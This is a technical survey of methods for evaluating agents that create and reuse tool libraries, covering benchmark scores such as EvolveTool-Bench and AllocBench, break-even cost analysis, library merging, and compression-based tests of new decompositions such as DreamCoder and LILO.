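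Some of those losses could be due to chance, so the evaluator should ask the 20 questions again with the old library. If one of the 16 questions fails the second time, the new functions probably account for only about one of the two losses. A system can run a similar check before it accepts a change. *Skill-V* (2026), for example, revises a skill only if the new version does no worse on the evidence the system has already collected.

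A library can also get worse when no one edits it, because the software its tools depend on changes. *When the World Is the Test Suite* cites Repo2Skill-Evo, a benchmark built from 105 software releases that each made some existing skills out of date. The best of six agents scored 69.7% at updating those skills.

### EvolveTool-Bench

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy built EvolveTool-Bench (April 2026) to measure the tool library separately from the agent's answers. It has 99 tasks, split into nine sessions of 11. Five sessions involve converting data, three involve numerical work, and one involves requests to web services. Many of the data tasks use invented file formats, so the model can't rely on an existing package or a format it saw in training.

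| Type of task | Tasks per session | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 3 | Introduce the tools that the agent starts with |
| Gap | 2 | Require an ability that those tools lack |
| Variant | 2 | Require the same ability for a different input |
| Compose | 1 | Require several abilities together |
| Regress | 1 | Return to an earlier ability to see if it still works |
| Adversarial | 2 | Present awkward inputs |

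In one session, for example, a gap task asks the agent to decode a format called ABR. Four later tasks, one of each remaining type, need the same decoder. If the agent passes the gap task and fails the regress task, the evaluator knows roughly when the agent lost the ability.

The benchmark gives each created tool a Tool Quality Score, the average of four parts:

TQS = (*C* + *R* + *G* + *Q*) / 4.

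*C* is correctness on hidden tests, *R* is robustness (whether the tool runs without crashing on awkward inputs), *G* is generality and *Q* is code quality. Each part ranges from 0 to 1. Averaging them lets neat code make up for wrong answers. One created tool, `compute_crc32`, calculates a checksum, a number that programs use to detect damaged data. It failed every hidden correctness test but scored 0.75 because it had full marks for the other three parts. `http_get_with_headers`, which Kaliyev and Maryanskyy present as an example of a correct tool, passed half of its tests and scored 0.62.

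The created tools averaged a quality score of about 0.34. A tool could reach that score with no correct outputs and no generality if it survived half of the awkward inputs and had a code-quality score of 0.86. An evaluator should report correctness separately or give a score of zero to any tool that fails its hidden tests.

A second score, Library Health, combines six parts: correct reuse, redundancy, use of the saved tools, composition, regression and quality on hidden tests. A score of this kind has the general form

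LH = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*₆*p*₆,

where each *p* is one part, scaled so that higher is better, and the weights *w* add up to 1. The table applies it to the invented spreadsheet agent, with equal weights and simple definitions chosen for this example:

| Part | Library of 12 functions | No created tools |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that reuse a saved function | 24/48 = 50% | 0% |
| Functions that don't duplicate another | 9/12 = 75% | 100% |
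| Functions used again | 5/12 = 42% | 0% |
| Questions solved that need several functions | 2/4 = 50% | 2/4 = 50% |
| Earlier successes that still succeed | 14/16 = 88% | 100% |
| Functions that pass all hidden tests | 6/12 = 50% | 0% |
| Library Health | 59% | 42% |

The agent without created tools gets 42% largely because an empty library has no duplicates and can't break anything. If the second and fifth parts shared 70% of the weight, the empty library would score higher, 74% to 71%. As with the reuse rates, deleting functions can raise the score. If the agent deletes the seven functions it never reused, including the three duplicates, and three of the remaining five pass all hidden tests, Library Health rises to 75% with equal weights, even if every answer stays the same. A smaller library may well be easier to search, but the remaining tools are no better.

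### ARISE and EvoSkill in the benchmark

The April comparison included two systems that save different things. ARISE's *Self-evolving agent framework* is the project page of a Python package that writes new functions when an agent fails. In its example, an agent fails three times to fetch a list of users that a web service spreads over several pages. ARISE then writes two functions, tests them in a sandbox (an isolated place to run code) and adds them to the library. The function that fetches the list passes a single test before being added.

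*EvoSkill* (Alzubi, Provenzano and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which one model studies the agent's failures and proposes a skill, and another writes it as a folder of instructions and, optionally, scripts. The harness then scores the agent with its whole set of skills on validation questions, which are separate from the final test questions. It keeps the new version only if the set of best versions so far has room or the new version scores higher than the weakest one in the set.

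This check can catch a new skill that interferes with an old one if the validation questions cover the old ability. The experiment on US Treasury documents had only 17 validation questions, so each one changed the score by about 6 points. EvoSkill raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 on the test questions from 60.6% to between 63.4% and 65.8%, depending on the amount of training data. Combining the skills from separate runs gave about 68%. Alzubi and colleagues conclude that the runs found complementary skills. That is plausible, but building the combined library also took several runs' worth of compute, and they evaluated each version only once.

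In EvolveTool-Bench, the systems completed between 63.6% and 68.2% of the tasks. The difference is four or five tasks out of 99, too few to be significant with one attempt per task, and the April results included no significance tests. With Claude Sonnet 4, ARISE had the lowest task completion but the highest Library Health, 51.7%. An agent that created no tools scored 41.4% on Library Health and 48.1% on reuse, presumably for reusing supplied tools. Therefore, 41.4% is a better baseline for Library Health than zero.

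Kaliyev and Maryanskyy report that the largest gap in Library Health is 18%, but these two scores differ by 10.3 points, or 25% in relative terms. The 18% must refer to a different pair of systems or to another measure, possibly the benchmark's composite score, so it would be a mistake to quote it as ARISE's advantage over an agent that creates nothing.

ARISE reports much better results on its own tasks, with gains of 9 to 42 percentage points in task success. The largest gain was on data-engineering tasks, where GPT-4o-mini went from 50% to 92%. Each comparison was with a condition labelled "No tools", and the page's results table doesn't include an equal-compute baseline. Those gains and the low completion in EvolveTool-Bench could both be accurate, since the tasks and baselines differ.

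One of the benchmark's authors also wrote ARISE. This doesn't invalidate the results, and the benchmark does report ARISE's low completion. But the choice of parts and weights determines which system has the healthiest library, so it would be useful for someone else to choose them.

The comparison with EvoSkill was also uneven because the benchmark's version used written strategies, whereas a folder in the original system can include working scripts. Measures such as the share of functions reused are of little use for evaluating a library of text. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy warn against judging the original systems by their adaptations.

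They later ran a test with a Claude Sonnet model, four repetitions and confidence intervals:

| System | Library Health compared with creating no tools | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation of CREATOR | +15.2 points | 8.0 to 23.4 |
| Version of ARISE | +12.0 points | 6.8 to 17.0 |

Both systems clearly scored higher than an agent that created no tools. Their intervals overlap a great deal, so the test doesn't show which of the two had the better library. The text-only adaptation of EvoSkill scored about 1.6 points higher than the agent that created no tools.

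The hidden tests were the most revealing part of the benchmark. `decode_abr_format` passed half of the tests the agent wrote for it but failed every hidden test. In the experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5, nearly all created tools failed their hidden tests. The agent that wrote each function in a single attempt had the highest task completion, although none of its 119 functions gave a correct output on those tests. Functions written by people passed all of the hidden tests, which shows that they could be passed.

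The benchmark provides less evidence about the problems of large libraries. The harness empties the library after each session, and the Sonnet version of ARISE wrote only 15 tools across all nine sessions. With so few tools, the agent hardly has to search. The reset also makes some duplicates unavoidable. The benchmark labels `decode_base64` a duplicate because the agent wrote it in several sessions, although each new session began without it.

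The sessions also include few tasks of the types that matter most for a library. Each session has only one regress task, so a single failure changes the regression score by 11 points. In the eight sessions Kaliyev and Maryanskyy used for the Haiku test, only four of the eight compose tasks had a reliable automatic check. They excluded the other four because judging answers by length or plausibility can inflate completion.

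### ToolLibGen and merging at scale

*ToolLibGen* (2025) builds libraries of a very different size. Its pipeline starts with questions and worked solutions in science, mathematics and medicine. GPT-5 turns steps of each solution into Python functions and revises them if they don't help GPT-4.1 answer the question. The pipeline then sorts the functions into narrow topics and merges those within each topic. One agent plans and writes the merged code. Another has GPT-4.1 answer the original questions using that code and sends back corrections, for up to three rounds.

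| Subject | Questions | Functions before merging | Tools after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 33,000 | 48,000 | 3,100 |
| Mathematics | 103,000 | 175,000 | 8,900 |
| Medicine | 100,000 | 142,000 | 5,800 |

The paper tests the tools on questions used to make them and on new ones from SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. For each question, the harness retrieves five tools. These are the accuracies with GPT-4.1:

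| Questions | No tools | Unmerged functions | Grouped by topic | Merged tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, used to make tools | 55.8% | 64.7% | 68.8% | 75.9% |
| Mathematics, used to make tools | 49.3% | 52.8% | 54.3% | 59.3% |
| Medicine, used to make tools | 66.7% | 71.4% | 73.4% | 75.6% |
| Science, new | 48.6% | 48.8% | 49.4% | 51.3% |
| Mathematics, new | 67.0% | 68.2% | 69.3% | 71.4% |
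| Medicine, new | 55.8% | 54.6% | 57.4% | 59.1% |

Comparing merged tools with unmerged functions is the fairest test of the library's organisation, because both come from the same solutions. Merging added 1.5 to 4.5 points on new questions across the three models tested. It added 3.8 to 13.7 points on the old questions, but those results can't show that the tools generalise. The instructions for writing tools encourage GPT-5 to store facts from a solution in the code, so a retrieved tool may contain much of the answer.

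The paper's averages for the old questions overstate some of the gains. With the small model Qwen3-8B, the merged tools lead KTCE, an earlier system that merges functions in pairs, by 8.7 points in the printed averages, but by about 5.2 points when the lead is calculated from the individual scores for the three subjects.

*ToolLibGen* attributes the improvement to retrieval. In a test with functions made from 1,000 to 20,000 mathematics questions, retrieval accuracy fell sharply for the unmerged functions as their number grew, but stayed high for the merged tools. However, the test favours merging. For an unmerged library, retrieval counts as successful only if it finds a function made from the same question, so finding an equally good function from another question counts as a failure. After merging, both functions may belong to one tool, and finding that tool counts as a success. The results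 for answer accuracy are better evidence that merging helps, but they don't isolate the effect of retrieval, because the merged code also went through extra rounds of testing and repair.

Merging can also lose abilities. This seems to happen in one of the paper's own examples, although the paper describes its process as preserving all functions. Two of the original tools apply Bayes' theorem, which updates a probability in light of evidence, and a third works out which blood-type genes a child can inherit. The merged tool calculates the probabilities but has no code for inheritance, so the model would have to work out that part itself. The merged tool is also harder to call, because one of the original functions takes four numbers, while its replacement takes structured text listing every hypothesis and piece of evidence.

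An evaluator can check whether a merged tool has lost any abilities by running the hidden tests for each function it replaced, with the inputs rewritten to fit the new interface. A separate test should have the agent call the tool itself, because a merged tool can do everything the old functions did and still be too complicated for the model to use.

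## Judging when an agent should build a tool

Building a tool is worthwhile only if similar tasks recur often enough. After a run, an evaluator can calculate which tools saved more work than they took to build. This doesn't show whether the agent decided sensibly, because a reasonable decision can still turn out badly.

### The break-even point

Let *C* be what the agent spends to write, test and save a tool, beyond the cost of answering the current question. Let *s* be what the tool saves each time a later task uses it. After *n* later uses the net gain is *ns* − *C*, so the tool pays for itself once

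*n* > *C* / *s*.

LATM's cost argument uses the same reasoning. *C* and *s* can be measured in tokens, money or time, as long as both use the same unit.

The formula applies directly to the system in *Compiled AI* (2026), which uses 9,600 tokens to generate a program for a workflow. The program then runs without calling a model. A model that handles each transaction itself uses 552 tokens per transaction, so the program starts saving tokens after 9,600/552 ≈ 17 transactions.

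*C* is usually harder to measure, because it should include failed attempts. When a model wrote skills for robots in *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), the median successful attempt cost $6.69, but nine failures in the main experiment cost between $10.97 and $48.28 each, which brought the total to $55 per finished skill. An evaluator who counted only the successes would set the break-even point about eight times too low.

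*MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) reports that creating a skill takes a median of 363,600 tokens and that each use saves about 139,000, and concludes that a skill breaks even after roughly three uses. However, the median excludes the 28 of 75 tasks for which the system produced no usable skill. If the failed attempts used as many tokens as the others, each usable skill took about 580,000 tokens and needs five uses to break even. The paper also measures the saving against using a skill written by people. For a user who has no such skill, *s* should be the saving over working without one.

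A tool that replaces several model calls can save a lot, because the model processes its instructions and the history again on every call. *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?* (2026) found a median of 14 calls per request with both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. But the saving per use, *s*, can also be zero or negative. On 12 tasks in *EvoClawBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini used at least as many tokens and cost at least as much with its saved skills as without them, so no number of uses would have recovered the tokens and money spent writing them. The skills did save time, and after 9 or 14 uses, depending on the workflow, they had saved as much time as it took to make them.

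Failed calls also reduce *s*. When Mak and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on APEX-Agents, 80.1% of its calls to reused tools succeeded, compared with 86.2% for code it wrote on the spot. A saved tool can also add to the cost of tasks that don't use it, since the harness may list it in every prompt. *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* (2026), which studies agents that operate graphical interfaces, includes a cost for each listed program. If that cost is *m* per task and the agent faces *N* tasks, the break-even point rises to (*C* + *Nm*)/*s*.

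### When the task may never return

An agent can estimate *C* and *s* before it builds, but not *n*. Suppose a type of task has probability *r* of never returning and otherwise returns *k* times on average. The expected gain from building a tool immediately is

(1 − *r*) × *k* × *s* − *C*.

In the invented spreadsheet example, suppose each function takes 6,000 tokens to build and saves 1,200 per reuse, so it breaks even after five reuses. The agent never reused seven of its 12 functions and reused the other five a total of 24 times. That makes *r* = 7/12 and *k* = 4.8, so the expected gain is 5/12 × 4.8 × 1,200 − 6,000 = −3,600 tokens per function. Building all 12 took 72,000 tokens, and the reuses saved 28,800.

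The agent could have done better by waiting. The table assumes that each function serves its own type of question and that the reuses are all the later questions of that type (one each for three functions, and 12 and 9 for the two popular ones):

| When the agent builds a function | Functions built | Later uses | Tokens spent | Tokens saved | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the first question of a type | 12 | 24 | 72,000 | 28,800 | −43,200 |
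| At the second | 5 | 19 | 30,000 | 22,800 | −7,200 |
| At the third | 2 | 17 | 12,000 | 20,400 | +8,400 |
| At the fourth | 2 | 15 | 12,000 | 18,000 | +6,000 |

For each question an agent lets pass before building a useful function, it loses one chance to reuse that function, but waiting also keeps it from building functions it won't need. An evaluator can make the same table from any log that records the type of each task and the resources it used. The rule that does best on one log may fit only that log, so the evaluator should test it on another.

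### AllocBench

Wang and Xu designed AllocBench to test whether models wait for such evidence. It gives a model a stream of 60 number problems and limits it to three tools. In a typical problem, the model must work out who survives when every sixth person in a circle drops out, or which number leaves certain remainders. Each problem has new numbers and a new cover story. The model is told that there are eight families of problems, but not which ones are common.

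Three frequent families share 85% of the probability and five rare ones share the other 15%. Each problem that a tool solves earns one point, including the problem for which the agent made it. A tool built at the first opportunity can therefore expect to earn:

- for a frequent family, 60 × 0.85/3 = 17 points
- for a rare family, 60 × 0.15/5 = 1.8 points

Three tools for frequent families would earn about 51 points, but replacing one with a tool for a rare family lowers the total to about 36. An agent that passes over a problem to gather evidence loses only one point. Wang and Xu also put a rare problem among the first three in each of their 24 streams, so an agent that builds for every new family always wastes at least one tool. In their simulations, building at the second occurrence of a family earned 43.0 points per stream, compared with 34.6 for building at the first.

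This advantage depends on a design that the model doesn't know. Wang and Xu also simulated streams in which every combination of frequencies was equally likely, a reasonable assumption for someone who knows only that there are eight families. In those streams, waiting for the second occurrence earned 37.0 points, against 36.7 for building at the first. The main text calls this benefit significant, but 0.3 points is tiny. Building at the first occurrence is therefore weak evidence of bad judgment by itself. A more informative test is whether a model changes its behaviour when the same stream arrives in a different form.

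### From coloured balls to working scripts

Wang and Xu present each stream in four ways, with the same hidden order of families:

- **Coloured balls:** the model draws balls and decides whether to keep a colour. Keeping one also collects every later ball of that colour.
- **Problems without code:** the model sees the number problems and can claim a solver for a family without writing it.
- **Unchecked code:** the model must write a function to claim a solver. The instructions ask for correct code, but the score doesn't depend on it.
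- **Working scripts:** the model writes scripts, which the harness runs on the current problem and which the model can run again later. It can also answer a problem directly.

The table shows the share of each model's tools (or kept colours) that it chose the first time it saw the family:

| Model | Coloured balls | Problems without code | Unchecked code | Working scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 33% | 99% | 100% |
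| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 0% | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | 29% | 85% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 0% | 39% | 100% |

Claude Opus 4.8 almost always waited with balls and almost never waited with scripts. GPT-5.6 Sol changed just as completely, but only when the scripts had to work. At 39% with unchecked code, it still waited more often than not, so having to write code doesn't by itself stop a model from waiting.

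The percentages leave out streams in which a model built nothing. This matters most for GPT-5.4-mini, which wrote no working script in 13 of the 24 streams and about 25 scripts altogether. Its main problem may have been that it rarely built anything. Both GPT models also ran with reasoning switched off in every framing, because the interface Wang and Xu used did not support tools with reasoning on. This setting can't explain why a model behaved differently with balls and scripts, but the models might wait more often with reasoning on.

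The framings also don't isolate a single cause. The move to unchecked code adds both the code and new instructions, including a reminder that the function must work for all later problems of its type. Wang and Xu acknowledge this. They suggest that training is responsible, because coding exercises usually come as unrelated problems and a model never gains anything by saving a script for later, but they haven't tested that explanation.

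The change in timing also lowered scores less than you might expect from the percentages. With three tools allowed, Haiku averaged 37.5 points with balls and 32.7 with unchecked code, out of a possible 49.7. With five tools allowed, it averaged 51.0 and 51.5. Building too early does little harm when the agent has tools to spare. Wang and Xu don't report this score for working scripts, because it would also depend on how well the models write them.

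The paper recommends having one agent decide when to build a tool and another write the code. This might suit Opus and Sol, which never claimed a solver on first sight when they didn't have to write it. It looks less promising for GPT-5.4-mini, which claimed no solver in 17 streams when it didn't have to write one.

### Training a model to wait

Wang and Xu then tried to teach waiting by reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, an older open model, on the coloured-ball game for 20 rounds, rewarding it for the balls it collected. A second network, which helped to judge each decision during training, knew the true frequencies of the colours, but Qwen did not. These are the shares of choices that Qwen made on first sight:

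| Framing | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured balls | 74% | 6% |
| Coins, arrows and potions instead of balls | 65% | 3% |
| Problems without code | 62% | 69% |
| Unchecked code | 76% | 67% |
| Working scripts | 91% | 95% |

Qwen learned to wait, and it still waited when other objects replaced the balls. On number problems, the trained and untrained versions did not differ significantly. A version trained slightly differently showed the same pattern.

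The unchecked-code result is hard to interpret because, after training, Qwen failed to make a valid tool call in 73% of its decisions, even after repeated attempts, and the harness counted each failure as a pass. The test with working scripts is cleaner because repeated attempts removed all such failures, and training made no difference there either.

Even with balls, Qwen's score rose only from 74.8% to 79.6% of the maximum after training, a gain within the margin of error. The experiment shows that a habit learned in one simple game doesn't necessarily carry over to writing scripts. Training on script-writing streams might still teach the habit, but Wang and Xu didn't try that with Qwen.

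### A cost instead of a limit

AllocBench's limit of three tools is artificial. Most real agents can save as many tools as they like, so building one for a rare family wastes tokens but doesn't prevent the agent from building a better one later. A limit may not even encourage planning. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro made about as many searches with a budget of 30 (13.8 on average) as with a budget of 100 (14.2), though neither budget was tight enough to force a choice.

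In an appendix, Wang and Xu come closer to real conditions by charging Claude Haiku 4.5 a stated number of points for each tool, though they keep the limit as well. At a charge of 10, a frequent family still earns about 7 points and a rare one loses about 8. At 24, even a frequent family loses about 7, so an agent should build almost nothing. These are the results with at most three tools. "Built on first sight" is the share of new families for which Haiku built immediately while it still had a tool left:

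| Charge per tool | Best possible score | Balls: built on first sight | Balls: score | Unchecked code: built on first sight | Unchecked code: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.7 | 23% | 37.5 | 97% | 32.7 |
| 10 | 19.7 | 5% | 10.1 | 100% | 2.9 |
| 24 | 0.1 | 6% | −33.4 | 99% | −38.5 |

Wang and Xu conclude that Haiku responds to the charge with balls but not with code. With balls, Haiku did wait longer before buying, but it still made purchases that it should have refused. At a charge of 24, it kept at least one colour in every stream and lost 33.4 points on average, when doing nothing would have scored zero. Stating the charge therefore reveals a weakness in the abstract version with balls too, at least in Haiku, the only model in this test.

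*When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* defines the budget in a way that suits real agents better. It compares the total cost of building and using programs with what the agent would have spent doing every task step by step. Only tasks that have already arrived add to the budget, so the agent can't justify a program by expected future use. The total also includes the cost of the agent taking over when a program fails, and of programs that stop working when the interface changes. The budget limits only cost, so an evaluator still has to check separately whether the tasks succeed.

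### A deployment that knows which tasks will return

For some agents, it is clear in advance which tools will be needed repeatedly. Kujanpää and colleagues describe a system at Amazon that handles alarms on warehouse docks, where staff sort packages and load them for departure. A written procedure sets out 44 checks, such as whether a robot's error rate has crossed a threshold, and 19 possible actions. Each alarm requires between three and ten of the checks. Because the same checks are bound to recur, Amazon builds a tool for each before the agent goes into service.

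In the older design, the main agent passed each check to a second agent, which wrote and ran new code to query the warehouse's data. To make a tool, the system first has the second agent run the check on three known cases. The tool maker, GLM-4.7, then writes a function based on the procedure and the record of those attempts, tests it on labelled cases and repairs it for up to three rounds. Of the 44 functions in the deployed library, 42 gave the right result on every held-out case. If a tool crashes, the agent goes back to writing code for that check.

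The results are Amazon's own, and the company withholds the actual response times. The table sets the median time of the older design with Qwen3 32B at 100. The times come from production and the error rates from 1,500 past alarms:

| Model | Way of working | Median response time | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | Second agent writes code | 100 | 2.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | Second agent calls tools | 58 | 1.8% |
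| GLM-4.5-Air | Second agent writes code | – | 1.7% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Second agent calls tools | – | 0.8% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Main agent calls tools | 26 | 0.7% |

Tools cut the median time by 42% with Qwen3 32B. The drop from 58 to 26 reflects both a new model and a simpler design, so Kujanpää and colleagues tested the design separately with GLM-4.5-Air. Letting the main agent call the tools directly cut that model's median time by 62%. The largest relative drop in errors they highlight is 53%, or about 14 fewer errors in 1,500 alarms.

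The versions with and without tools were fine-tuned differently, which could have affected their accuracy. To check this, Kujanpää and colleagues switched off the tools in the Qwen agent trained with them. It got 96.9% of alarms right, about the same as the 97.2% for the agent trained without tools. The improvement therefore more likely came from the tools than from the fine-tuning.

Building the library took about 800,000 tokens. In production, the tools reduced the agent's output from 14,998 to 6,225 tokens per alarm, a saving of 8,773. A rough break-even point is

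800,000 / 8,773 ≈ 91 alarms.

The tools have since served more than 5,000 alarms, so together they have saved many times more tokens than it took to build them. The average tool took about 18,000 tokens to build and, with three to ten checks per alarm, saves roughly 900 to 2,900 per use. It therefore has to run about 7 to 21 times to save as many tokens as it took to build. A check on a rarely used branch of the procedure might not run that often, but it could still be worth having for its accuracy, since a wrong decision can shut down equipment or change staffing.

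This estimate treats tokens from different models as equal and leaves out human work. Experts specified the logic that the researchers used to label about 16,000 cases, although a version of the system that needed no labels came within three points of the deployed one in tests. People also review new versions of a tool before deployment, and this work continues after the library is finished because the data sources change. One source switched from percentages to decimals without notice, changing 75 to 0.75, and an agent that monitors the tools' logs detected the shift.

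## Telling new decompositions from rearranged library code

Every program combines existing operations, so an evaluator must decide what to compare a created tool with before judging whether it is new. Wang and colleagues similarly say that what counts as a tool depends on the actions a model starts with, so a tool could be a function built into the programming language, an external package or a function for one particular task. As an example of a combination worth naming, they give the expression `(fold xs (λ (n x) (+ 1 n)) 0)`, which calculates the length of a list by adding 1 for each item. It uses only basic operations, but its purpose is hard to see. A function called `length` adds no new operation, but it makes later programs shorter and clearer.

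"New" can mean at least three things:

- **New to the library:** no function that the agent has already saved does the same job.
- **New relative to existing code:** the model did not take the function from public code that it saw in training.
- **New as a decomposition:** the function belongs to a way of dividing up a family of problems that the agent did not start with, and that makes other problems in the family easier.

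Newness to the library is the easiest kind to check. The system in *SCALAR* (2026), which learns skills for game tasks such as crafting a stone pickaxe, discards any proposed skill whose effects the existing skills can already achieve. For code, this rule is too strict if it counts combinations of existing functions, because it would reject `length`, which can be written with `fold`. An evaluator can instead compare the new function's outputs with those of each saved function separately.

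The origin of a function is much harder to establish. Evaluators usually can't search a commercial model's training data. They can search public code for the same function, but a match means only that the model may have copied it, and without a match the model may still have seen the design in another programming language or under other names. The agents that Orlanski and colleagues tested, for instance, rebuilt the design of an existing Rust library while working offline.

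To show that a decomposition is useful, an evaluator needs problems that the agent did not have while it was making its library. Four tests provide different parts of the evidence:

| Test | What a good result supports | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Check for triviality | The function does more than wrap an existing operation | Whether it is correct, useful or new |
| Compression of held-out solutions | The library contains structure that the problems share | Where the model got that structure |
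| Relabelled tasks | The agent can find a tool without familiar names to guide it | Whether a familiar kind of puzzle helped |
| Tasks built from a known library | The agent found the parts that the tasks share | Whether it would do so on real tasks |

### Trivial functions and complexity scores

Cyclomatic complexity, a common measure of how simple a function is, counts the independent paths through its code. A function without branches scores 1, and each loop or condition adds 1. The invented `total_for_month` has one loop and one condition, so it scores 3, or 4 if the evaluator also counts the `and` in its condition.

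Berlot-Attwell and colleagues calculated these scores for the functions that TroVE saved with Llama 3.1. The average was below 1.5 for five of the seven sets of questions:

| Questions | Average cyclomatic complexity | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 2.50 | 37 |
| Number theory | 2.50 | 51 |
| Prealgebra | 1.42 | 25 |
| WTQ | 1.33 | 58 |
| HiTab | 1.29 | 60 |
| TabMWP | 1.10 | 91 |
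| Precalculus | 1.00 | 84 |

The two measures give quite different rankings. The counting functions have the most paths but are among the shortest. The precalculus score comes from a single function, apparently `area_triangle`, which calculates a triangle's area from the coordinates of its corners. It has no branches, but it does more than `is_multiple_of_12`, which scores 2 because it contains an `if`. Functions with low scores are therefore worth reading before judging them trivial.

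Complexity also has little to do with correctness. A random sample of three TroVE functions included `number_of_groups`, which divides one number by another and rounds down, `is_multiple_of_12`, and this function:

```python
def is_cube(x):
    return x ** 3 == x
```

The function should return true for cubes such as 8 and 27, but the only integers for which it returns true are −1, 0 and 1. A correct version could also fit on one line and score 1. Three functions are too few to estimate how common such errors are, but they show why an evaluator should read some of the library.

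The functions from AgentOptimizer are harder to classify. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues drew one at random that calculates the volume and side area of a cone from its radius and height. Others, such as `solve_math_problem`, are general-purpose solvers. A solver that passes the whole problem to SymPy applies to many more questions than `is_multiple_of_12`, but it doesn't divide the problem into parts, so it is no better evidence of a new decomposition.

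An agent with only a Python interpreter did about as well as one with AgentOptimizer's functions, so Berlot-Attwell and colleagues infer that the model could easily have recalled those functions from training. This shows that the agent didn't need the functions, but the model might have solved the problems without recalling them. A more direct check is to give the model only a function's description, in several fresh sessions, and ask it to write the code. If it nearly always produces an equivalent function, it probably gains little from having a saved copy.

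In the invented spreadsheet example, 21 of the 24 reuses are of `add_up`, which only calls Python's `sum`, or `largest`, which only calls `max`. The other 10 functions have 3 reuses in total. Excluding the two trivial functions lowers the average from 2.0 reuses per function to 0.3, and the share of solved questions that involve a reuse from 50% to 6%. An evaluator should report such figures both with and without trivial tools.

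Short code can still be useful. The one lemma that LEGO-Prover reused word for word, *a*^(*mn*) = (*a*^*m*)^*n*, has a one-line proof that only cites `powr_powr`, a lemma that comes with Isabelle and states the same rule. The reused lemma was a new and useful addition to LEGO-Prover's library, even though Isabelle already had the rule.

### Compression as a test of shared structure

If problems share a part, an agent can define it once and write shorter solutions that call it. The library has to save more code than it adds, however. Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *LILO*, express this by choosing the function *f* that minimizes

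|*f*| + Σ |REWRITE(π)|,

where |*f*| is the length of the function and the sum is the total length of all the programs π after the system has rewritten them to use it.

Length can simply be the number of words, counted as in the soft-reuse score. That makes `total_for_month` 22 words long. A program needs 17 words to do the same calculation without it and 4 words to call it. The trivial function `largest` is 4 words long, and calling it takes as many words as calling `max`. If programs use each function five times, the totals are:

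| Function | Without the function | With the function, including its definition |
|---|---|---|
| `total_for_month` | 5 × 17 = 85 words | 22 + 5 × 4 = 42 words |
| `largest` | 5 × 3 = 15 words | 4 + 5 × 3 = 19 words |

`total_for_month` starts to save words at its second use, but `largest` never saves any, however often the agent calls it. Measuring compression can therefore identify a trivial tool that has a high reuse count.

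The programs in this calculation need to come from held-out problems. Otherwise, a function that only returns the answer to question 17 would look useful, because defining and calling it takes 7 words, while the calculation it replaces takes 17.

A tool-making agent also can't see its future tasks when it decides what to save. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) distinguishes compressing a fixed collection of programs from forming abstractions as tasks arrive. A library that compresses past solutions well may be a poor choice if the tasks change.

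#### DreamCoder

*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) is the clearest example of compression producing a decomposition. The system starts with a few basic functions and searches for programs that solve a set of tasks. It then rewrites the solutions in many equivalent ways to find shared parts, and adds a part to the library if doing so reduces the combined length of the library and the solutions. It also trains a neural network on its own solutions and on programs it generates from the library, and uses the network to guide the next search.

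DreamCoder measures length by probability:

total length = −log P(*L*) + Σ −log P(ρ | *L*),

where *L* is the library and ρ is the solution to each task. With base-2 logarithms, choosing one of eight equally likely functions costs 3 bits. Each function added to the library gives a program more options at every step, so it has to make solutions short enough to compensate.

On tasks with lists of numbers, DreamCoder first made a function that filters a list. It used this function to find the largest number and then the *n*th largest. It then sorted a list by taking the largest number, the second largest and so on. The sorting program needs five function calls with the library, but 32 with the starting functions alone.

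The shorter program is far easier to find. If each step had 10 functions to choose from without the library and 30 with it, a search through programs of the right length would cover 10³² possibilities without the library but only 30⁵, or about 24 million, with it. These function counts are invented, and a real search has further rules that limit the choices. The library functions are all recombinations of simpler ones, yet together they make a practically impossible search manageable.

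Ellis and colleagues also tested the system on held-out problems. After training on 128 text-editing tasks, it solved 79.6% of 108 others within 10 minutes, compared with 3.7% before training. Part of this improvement comes from the neural network, so to test the library's contribution, they compared the full system with versions that couldn't add functions or that saved whole solutions without looking for shared parts. The full system solved the most held-out tasks in every domain. Its advantage over the version that saved whole solutions shows that dividing solutions into parts helped more than remembering them whole.

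DreamCoder's neural network had not learned from public code, so the origin of its functions is also unusually clear. In one experiment, DreamCoder started with a small set of operations from the 1959 version of the programming language Lisp and solved 20 introductory programming exercises. It reinvented `fold`, which reduces a list to a result, and `unfold`, which builds a list, and then used them to define functions such as `map` and `filter`. Programmers have known these functions for decades, but DreamCoder could not have copied them. The researchers chose the exercises, so the result doesn't show that DreamCoder would find a good decomposition for every collection of tasks.

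#### LILO

LILO adds language models to this approach. OpenAI's Codex model writes solutions, a program called Stitch shortens them by factoring out the parts they share, and another language model names and describes those parts. The system also searches for solutions without a language model, as DreamCoder does.

To separate the library from the model that made it, Grand and colleagues froze the final library and gave it to a search program that used no language model. They did the same with the libraries of other systems, with the same time limit. These are the average shares of test tasks solved over three runs:

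| Library | Text editing | Questions about scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting functions only | 22.0% | 29.1% | 0.9% |
| DreamCoder | 41.6% | 91.6% | 30.6% |
| Made afterwards from solutions by Codex and search | 55.7% | 89.0% | 27.6% |
| LILO | 64.3% | 92.6% | 41.1% |

This is strong evidence that the libraries contain useful structure, because the search program has no memorized code to make up for what they lack. The differences between the systems are less certain, especially on the scene questions, where LILO's lead over DreamCoder is well within the variation between runs.

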